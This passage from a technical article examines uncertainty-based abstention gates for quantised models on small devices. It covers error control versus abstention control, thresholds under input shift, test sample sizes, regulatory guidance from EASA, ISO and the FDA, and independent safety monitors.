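A small formula combines the signals into an uncertainty *U* between 0 and 1. Engineers fit its weights before deployment on labelled examples that include corrupted and unfamiliar inputs, so only the threshold is free of labels. The device then mixes *U* with the ordinary confidence *C*:

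*r* = 0.7*U* + 0.3(1 − *C*)

With *U* = 0.60 and *C* = 0.80, *r* is 0.48. The device keeps a running estimate of the 90th percentile of its scores and abstains when *r* reaches it. A separate controller holds abstentions to 15% of inputs in the long run.

The score is weak when an unfamiliar object stays in front of a camera. The object can produce the same wrong label in every frame, and three of the four signals would then indicate stability. In the published tests, removing the temporal signals lowered the average area under the precision-recall curve for detecting accuracy drops on corrupted CIFAR-10 from 0.54 to 0.46. The AUROC for separating right predictions from wrong ones was 0.88 on digits and 0.87 on CIFAR-10, slightly above QUTE's results. However, as in the SNAP-UQ paper, the rival methods' image results match those published by Ghanathe and Wilton to two decimal places. Two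 tables also conflict on TCUQ's time per input for spoken words on the smaller board, with 169 milliseconds in one and 48 in the other.

### Controlling errors or only abstentions

Lamaakal and colleagues call the 10% setting a "target risk level", but they measure risk control by comparing that level with the share of inputs whose score reaches the threshold. They do not report the error rate among accepted inputs. Such a rule controls how often the device abstains, which helps limit calls to a server or a doctor, but it cannot control errors.

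Suppose a camera's model gets 4,000 of 10,000 foggy frames wrong. A device that abstains on 10% of the frames rejects 1,000. Even if every rejected frame is an error, 3,000 of the 9,000 accepted predictions are wrong, or 33%. At the 15% limit, 29% are still wrong. A better uncertainty score cannot fix this, because the rule rejects too few frames. The rule also removes a useful warning, because the abstention rate in the device's log returns to about 10% while the errors continue.

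More generally, a rule that uses only the model's outputs cannot control errors without an assumption about how scores relate to errors. Two streams of inputs can produce identical outputs even if every prediction is right in one and half are wrong in the other, and the rule would make the same decisions in both.

*Seeing the Options* (2026) reports a milder form of the problem in models that choose among options or abstain. The researchers set each model's threshold at the same quantile of its unlabelled scores. One design then wrongly abstained on about 5% of answerable cases, and another on 6.9%.

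Unlabelled data can control something more relevant when engineers still have the original model. Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026), in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, set a threshold on the lead of the quantised model's best score over its second-best, since rounding reverses only narrow leads. Engineers run both versions on unlabelled inputs and record, for each input, the most that rounding moved the winner's score relative to any rival's. With 500 inputs and a 5% target, the threshold is again the 476th smallest value. (The paper's text has "largest" in place of "smallest", which would set the threshold far too low.)

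The device can then run the quantised model alone. As long as new inputs resemble the earlier ones, the gate will accept answers that differ from the original model's on at most 5% of all inputs. If the gate accepts only 20% of inputs, up to a quarter of the accepted answers could still differ. Like other comparisons of the two versions, the method cannot detect errors that both make.

### When the inputs change

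A refitted threshold loses its guarantee when the inputs stop resembling the calibration examples. This can happen when difficult cases become more common, even if no new kind of input appears. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* tested this by setting a threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then making half of the test questions hard. Qwen's average risk rose to 9.9%, and its risk exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, the average risk was 3.4% and no trial exceeded the limit.

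The researchers defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, so the test was partly circular. When they used another model's confidence instead, the single threshold still failed in 31% of trials. Much of the success of separate thresholds also comes from answering fewer questions. The study's full method combines thresholds for several groups. In a related test of that method, a single threshold strict enough to give the same coverage protected the worst group about equally well in five of six comparisons.

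A threshold fitted on one task can be too lenient or too cautious on another. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a threshold fitted on one set of trivia questions, TriviaQA, accepted 29% of the questions in another set, PopQA. So many of the accepted answers were wrong that never answering would have scored better. A threshold fitted on PopQA was too cautious for TriviaQA.

Weighted conformal prediction can correct for a known change in the mix of inputs. If night frames make up 10% of the calibration set but 40% of the frames in use, each night example gets a weight of 4 and each daytime example a weight of 2/3. With 500 examples, the weighted set is about as informative as 250 equally weighted ones. The method assumes that the relation between images and correct labels stays the same within each group, and engineers usually have to estimate the weights. It cannot correct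 for fog if the calibration set contains no foggy images to reweight.

The language-model study tried weighting when it moved Llama's threshold from MMLU-Pro to ARC, an easier set of questions. Coverage was 28.8% with the old threshold, 37.7% with weighting and 70.4% with a threshold fitted on 500 ARC questions. The comparison includes only coverage, so it does not show whether weighting kept the risk within the limit. With 25 ARC questions, the method could not certify any threshold.

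Adaptive conformal inference needs no estimate of the change, but it does need labels. After each case, the device adjusts its working error rate:

*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ*(*α* − *e*ₜ)

Here *e*ₜ is 1 if the label set omits the correct label and 0 otherwise. With a 5% target and *γ* = 0.01, each miss lowers *α*ₜ by 0.0095, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.0005. However the inputs change, the average miss rate is guaranteed to be within one percentage point of 5% over 10,000 cases, but only within ten points over 1,000. If *α*ₜ starts at 5%, six misses in a row push it below zero and the device returns every possible label, which for a gate is equivalent to abstaining.

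Setting the threshold again requires labels, but a gate tends to provide them only for the inputs it rejects. A doctor may label the heart recordings that a monitor rejects, for example, but nobody labels the ones it accepts. Engineers would also have to send a random sample of accepted recordings for review, because those are where a missed error does harm.

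## The validation needed before an estimate controls a safety decision

Resetting the threshold is only one part of validating a gate. Before the gate controls a safety decision, its developer also needs evidence that, under stated conditions, the shipped system accepts wrong outputs no more often than a given rate and its fallback is safe and available.

For a delivery robot that crosses streets, the claim might apply in daylight, on dry or wet roads, at up to 15 km/h. In those conditions, the robot may treat an occupied path as clear in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian. When the gate rejects an output, the robot must stop within one second, with or without a network connection.

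The error rate depends on which encounters are counted, so developers should report it among dangerous cases as well as among accepted outputs. Suppose the robot accepts 100,000 images as showing a clear path, and 100 of them contain a pedestrian. The error rate among accepted outputs is 1 in 1,000. But if only 200 images altogether contained a pedestrian, the error rate among dangerous cases is 1 in 2.

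An error rate per image can sound safer than it is. A camera that makes 30 decisions per second makes 108,000 per hour, so an error rate of 1 in a million means a wrong decision about every nine hours of driving.

The fallback needs its own limit on failure rate. If the gate rejects 20% of inputs and the fallback fails on 1% of those, the system has no safe response to 1 in 500 inputs. If the system's limit is 1 in 1,000, that is twice the limit before counting wrong outputs that the gate accepts.

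### Testing the build that ships

Most of the experiments so far measured uncertainty on a workstation, often with simulated rounding. A safety test has to use the final integer build on the target chip, because overflow, merged layers or a different maths library can change the scores. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, distinguishes the trained model from the inference model, the converted version that runs on the device, in its concept paper on machine learning, and expects developers to verify both.

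Before the test, engineers should freeze everything that can affect a decision: the weights, bit-widths, compiler settings, image preparation, number of random samples, threshold and fallback rules. They also need separate data for fitting the threshold and for the final test. If they adjust the threshold after seeing the test results, they have used the test data for fitting and need new test data. EASA warns that going back to change the model may also invalidate the test set.

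Repeated attempts at validation weaken the evidence from a pass, even when each attempt uses fresh data. Suppose a build has an error rate exactly at the limit and a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a team tests 20 such builds on separate data, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, so the team should report all the attempts.

Running the test on the chip is often practical. One board could process 3 million inputs in about three days at 83 milliseconds per input, the fastest time reported for UR2M. But it would need six months at the 5.36 seconds per input that one of the heart classifiers takes with dropout.

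For slow models, engineers can write a PC emulator that performs the same integer arithmetic as the chip. They run a varied set of inputs on both and check that every output matches bit for bit. If all the outputs match, the emulator can process the rest of the test set. Engineers still have to test timing, temperature, memory limits and the real sensor on the device. EASA allows verification on a different platform if the developer assesses how the differences could affect the model, but it also expects the complete system to be tested on the target platform with its sensors.

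### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the true error rate among accepted cases is *p*. The probability of finding no errors in *n* independent cases is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a test of *n* accepted cases finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* that gives such a result a probability of 5%. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/*n*. A developer who wants to show that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 accepted cases with no errors. A limit of 1 in a million needs about 3 million.

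Every error found in the test raises the number of cases required:

| Wrong outputs accepted in the test | Cases needed for 1 in 1,000 | Cases needed for 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4,700 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6,300 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10,500 | 10.5 million |
| 10 | 17,000 | 17.0 million |

Engineers have to choose a row before the test. If they start with 3,000 cases, find one error and then add 1,700 more, they have given themselves two chances to pass, so the confidence is below 95%.

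The smallest test, which allows no errors in 3,000 cases, is also hard to pass. A gate with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit of 1 in 1,000, has only a 22% chance of passing. Its chance rises to about 77% in a test of 17,000 cases that allows up to ten errors.

These numbers are for accepted cases only. A gate that accepts 80% of inputs needs 3,750 inputs to produce 3,000 accepted ones. The 4-bit Gemma model that answered about 6% of science questions would need more than 50,000 inputs.

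When error rates are very low, wrong labels can far outnumber the model errors that a test is meant to count. If people mislabel 1 in 1,000 examples, a test with 3 million cases contains about 3,000 wrong labels. Someone would have to recheck every apparent error. Wrong labels can also hide real errors when the labeller and the model make the same mistake.

### Neighbouring video frames

The 3/*n* rule assumes that each case is an independent chance for the system to fail. At 30 frames per second, 3,000 frames are only 100 seconds of video. If the camera recognises a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably recognise the same person in the next, because the clothing and light are the same, so the second frame adds very little evidence about other pedestrians.

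A standard correction estimates how many independent cases a set of clips is worth:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of frames in each clip and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in the same clip. For 100 clips of 30 frames with a correlation of 0.9, the 3,000 frames are equivalent to about 111 independent cases. With no errors, the upper bound is about 2.7%, compared with 0.1% if the frames were independent. Even a correlation of 0.1 would make the bound almost four times as high as it would be for independent frames.

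A test with no errors gives no information about *ρ*, so it is safer to count each clip once, as a failure if the gate accepts a wrong output in any frame. A hundred clips without a failure give an upper bound of 3% on the share of clips that fail. If every clip has the same number of accepted frames, this bound also applies to the share of accepted frames that are wrong, because that share cannot be higher than the share of failed clips.

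To support a limit of 1 in 1,000, the robot's developer would need about 3,000 separate encounters, with different people and on different streets and days. Repeated samples from one source don't count as separate cases in other kinds of data either. Thousands of heartbeats from one patient cover only that patient, and making 15 artificially corrupted copies of each of 200 photographs still leaves only 200 scenes.

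### Testing the cases that matter most

An average over all test cases can hide a dangerous subgroup. If 150 of the 3,000 encounters took place at night and none failed, the upper bound on the failure rate at night is 2%, twenty times the overall limit. Supporting a claim that the system fails in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters at night takes about 3,000 night encounters without a failure.

Testing many subgroups also increases the chance that at least one bound is wrong. With ten independent groups and a 95% bound for each, that chance can be as high as 40%. To have at least 95% confidence in all ten, engineers can use a 99.5% bound for each group. This requires about 5,300 error-free cases per group, or 53,000 in total.

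The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, recommends in a 2025 draft that developers report results for important subgroups, such as those defined by patient age, hospital or recording equipment. It also recommends confidence intervals for all performance estimates. If a device can use several thresholds, developers should report results at each one, broken down by subgroup where applicable. The FDA says test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.

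Corrupted inputs need separate tests because compression can change many more decisions in fog than on clear images. Engineers should also test combinations, such as rain on a dirty lens at night. Some sensor faults cannot be detected from a single image. If a camera freezes and keeps sending its last picture of an empty road, the model can be confident and correct about that picture while a pedestrian steps out. To detect this, the device has to check when each image was taken.

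For OOD inputs, the main measure is how often the gate accepts an output that leads to a dangerous action. The total risk also depends on how common these inputs are. If the gate wrongly accepts 5% of unfamiliar objects, and these make up 1% of inputs, it makes 1 wrong acceptance per 2,000 inputs. If they make up 10%, the rate rises to 1 per 200. Developers rarely know this share in advance, so they should report the wrong-acceptance rate separately from the total risk and state the share they assumed.

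They should also reserve some kinds of unfamiliar object entirely for testing, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with groups of heart disease. A gate tuned on trailers, wheelchairs and animals may work on new pictures of these but fail on a fallen tree. The test will still miss any kind of object that nobody thought to collect.

Ranking failures by harm helps decide where to use the test budget. If the robot mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian, it still stops. A needless stop is annoying and sometimes dangerous. Treating an occupied path as clear can kill someone, so that error needs the strictest limit and the largest sample. The type of error also matters in the mouth-lesion study, where the 4% error rate consisted entirely of missed cancers.

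### What the official texts ask for

EASA's concept paper is the most explicit of the current texts about converting a trained model into an inference model. Under its guidance, developers should document any pruning or quantisation after training and assess how it affects the model. They should set tolerances for differences between the two models' outputs, validate every conversion step, and record the software and hardware used. They should then check that the inference model has kept the intended properties and retest it on ordinary, noisy, adverse and out-of-distribution inputs.

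EASA lists the choice of arithmetic, such as a fixed-point format, among the changes that developers can make during implementation if they do not affect the model's behaviour or performance. A team could make a serious mistake by checking only accuracy and missing a change in the confidence scores. For a system with a gate, the properties to preserve should include the decision to accept or reject each input, coverage and risk.

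EASA also expects the system to indicate how confident it is in its outputs, based on measurements or an uncertainty estimate, and to monitor whether that confidence stays within a specified level. It separately asks for a check that the inputs are within the conditions the developer designed the system for. But EASA does not specify how well calibrated the confidence must be or how reliably it must rank errors. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes more broadly that no regulatory guidelines specify the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives.

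Under the concept paper, which is guidance, EASA will initially accept only applications whose machine-learning parts are outside the most critical assurance levels. For aircraft equipment, this excludes levels A and B, which apply to functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

EASA published this version, Issue 2, in March 2024. According to *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), the agency published a proposed Issue 3 on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. The proposal continues the work towards future rules and adds systems that can operate with little or no human involvement.

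EASA is also drafting more formal specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as a response to the European Union's AI Act. It published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second would follow in 2026.

The main standards for road vehicles come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that occur even when nothing has broken, such as when a camera works as designed but fails to recognise a pedestrian in low sunlight. It requires developers to look for the conditions that trigger such failures and show that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from situations they have not yet identified.

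ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this kind of reasoning to AI in vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish with less agreement than a full standard requires. It covers design errors, random hardware faults and inadequate outputs, which would include a pedestrian missed because of rounding. ISO's public summaries of the two texts do not mention quantisation or set a minimum quality for confidence scores.

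The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that developers keep test data away from the people building the model, set performance criteria in advance and assess risks in both normal and fault conditions. It also recommends processing test data in a way that matches the final software. The labelling should explain any extra measure that gives context to an output, which would include a confidence score shown to a doctor. If users can change the threshold, the labelling should explain when to do so and how to see the current setting.

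The FDA had earlier listed finalising this guidance among its lower priorities, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that it had become a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year. The guidance is still a draft, and even the final version will be a set of recommendations.

| Text | Status | Conversion | Uncertainty output |
|---|---|---|---|
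| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance, March 2024; Issue 3 proposed in June 2026 | Set tolerances, validate each step and test the inference model | Indicate confidence and monitor it; no minimum quality |
| ISO 21448 | Standard, 2022 | No specific rule in the public summary | No specific rule in the public summary |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Specification, December 2024 | No specific rule in the public summary | No specific rule in the public summary |
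| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft, January 2025 | Match test-data processing to the final software | Explain extra measures and report results at each threshold |

None of these texts gives an ECE or AUROC value that is enough to justify using a gate. The developer still has to choose an acceptable rate for each kind of harm and show that the system stays within it.

### After a new compiler, chip or bit-width

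A new compiler, chip or bit-width creates a new build, and the old test results do not automatically apply to it.

EASA lists which objectives apply again when a developer moves a model to a new platform. They include all the main objectives for implementing and testing the inference model, and those for indicating and monitoring confidence. EASA expects no change in the objective that covers quantisation. This makes sense if the new chip runs the same integer model. But if the new chip needs four bits where the old one used eight, the model has changed, and the developer should assess the quantisation again.

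Engineers can save much of the labelling work by comparing the old and new builds on the same inputs. The new build can add a wrong acceptance only if it accepts an input that the old build rejected, or accepts it with a different answer. As shares of all inputs,

wrong acceptances (new) ≤ wrong acceptances (old) + changed acceptances

Engineers can find the changed acceptances without labels. Suppose the old build's upper bound was 1 in 1,000 inputs, and engineers find no changed acceptances in 30,000 new, independent inputs. The upper bound for changes is then 1 in 10,000, so the new build's upper bound is 1.1 in 1,000. Each of the two original bounds holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence.

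If 300 of 30,000 acceptances change, engineers can label only those 300. They should also include corrupted and unfamiliar inputs in the comparison. Many changes, or a change to a dangerous kind of error, would justify repeating the full test.

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can plan some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, the tests they must pass and their possible effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed updates without a new marketing application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Other changes may still need a new submission.

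A company that expects to replace a chip could propose the change in a predetermined change control plan, with limits on changed gate decisions as one of the tests. The FDA issued its first final guidance on these plans on 4 December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*) and the current version on 18 August 2025 (National Law Review, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, 2025).

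### Whether the gate can be the only safeguard

Engineers disagree about how much safety an imperfect gate can provide. Some point out that the system does not act on the wrong outputs the gate rejects. In the invented example at the start, the system would have acted on all 500 errors without the gate, instead of 80.

This argument depends on a safe fallback. Suppose a car's camera makes 100 errors in a million decisions, and 1 in 100 errors causes a crash. Without a gate, the expected number of crashes is 1. A gate catches 80 of the errors but also rejects 10,000 correct outputs, and the car makes an emergency stop whenever the gate rejects an output. If 1 in 10,000 stops causes a crash, the stops cause about 1.0 crashes and the remaining errors cause 0.2, so the gate raises the expected total from 1 to about 1.2.

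With these numbers, the gate reduces crashes only if fewer than about 1 in 12,600 stops causes a crash. Slowing down gently might meet that limit where an emergency stop would not. Sending a case to a person is not always safe either, because the person may be busy or trust the model too much. EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

Critics object that the prediction and the uncertainty estimate usually come from the same features, so both can fail together. For example, if a person carrying a large box produces the same features as a parked van, neither temperature scaling nor more samples from the last layer can reveal the mistake.

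Suppose a model makes 10 errors per 1,000 inputs. Nine are ordinary errors, and the gate catches 99% of these. The tenth is a shared failure, which the gate never catches. The gate therefore accepts 1.09 errors per 1,000 inputs, about eleven times as many as if it caught 99% of all errors. Even if it caught every ordinary error, it would still accept 1 error per 1,000 inputs.

An independent monitor uses different information from the model it checks. For the robot, this could be a radar or distance sensor that stops it if anything is in its path, regardless of the camera's output. For a device that gives drug doses, it could be a fixed maximum that no model can override. A second network that uses the same camera is less independent, since fog or a dirty lens affects both. A lower-precision copy of the same model is even less independent, and Khan and T found that it added almost nothing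 to the original's entropy.

Even weak correlation matters when failures are rare. If the gate and the monitor fail with probabilities *a* and *b*, the probability that both fail is

*ab* + *ρ*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

where *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. If each fails 1% of the time and they are independent, both fail in 1 in 10,000 cases. A correlation of 0.01 doubles that rate, and a correlation of 0.1 makes it eleven times higher. EASA therefore advises developers who use redundant parts to check that their errors are uncorrelated.

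Developers can avoid assuming independence by testing the monitor on cases where the gate has failed. Suppose tests show with 95% confidence that the gate accepts wrong outputs in at most 1 in 1,000 cases. If engineers then collect 300 independent examples of these errors and the monitor catches them all, they can be 95% confident that it misses at most 1% of such errors. Together, the gate and monitor would then accept wrong outputs in at most 1 in 100,000 cases, with at least 90% confidence.

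Finding 300 accepted errors at that rate could take 300,000 ordinary cases, so engineers would probably search for difficult cases or stage them. The result then applies only if the errors in those cases resemble the ones that happen in use. For example, engineers can learn little about failures caused by glare from a simulator that cannot reproduce it.

Trusting the gate is justified when the fallback does little harm and tests of the complete system can show that it meets the required failure rate. Such tests may be able to confirm a limit of 1 in 1,000. They already count failures shared by the gate and the model, provided the test cases include them in realistic proportions, so the developer does not need to prove that the two fail independently. A gate is also worthwhile as an extra precaution on a system that is safe enough without it.

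An independent monitor is needed when a wrong prediction that passes the uncertainty check could kill someone, when unfamiliar inputs are likely, or when the required error rate is too low to test directly. Testing a limit of 1 in a million takes about 3 million independent, correctly labelled cases, which few teams can collect. Other teams have to combine evidence about several safeguards, and they can multiply the failure rates only if they have measured how often the safeguards fail together.

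A monitor can also cause harm. If it raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 images at 30 images per second, the robot will stop about every 33 seconds. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce these stops but delay the response to a real pedestrian. The final test therefore has to run the model, gate, monitor and fallback together.

### Monitoring in use

Evidence gathered before release weakens as streets, patients and sensors change. EASA asks developers to decide in advance which data to record, which values to watch, what limits to set and how often to check them. For a gate, the record should include the build, the uncertainty score, the decision and whether the fallback worked in time. Chips that produce their own random noise also need a direct check for drift.

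Suppose people also review a random sample of 100 independent accepted cases each week, and the team takes the gate out of service if the model was wrong on two or more. This rule would cause a false alarm about once every four years if the true error rate stayed at 1 in 1,000, and would detect a rise to 1 in 100 after about four weeks on average.

At 10,000 accepted cases per week, the system would wrongly accept nearly 400 cases during those four weeks. That many errors might be tolerable for an app that identifies plants. For the robot, the team should investigate after a single serious error or near miss, and the independent monitor has to prevent harm in the meantime.
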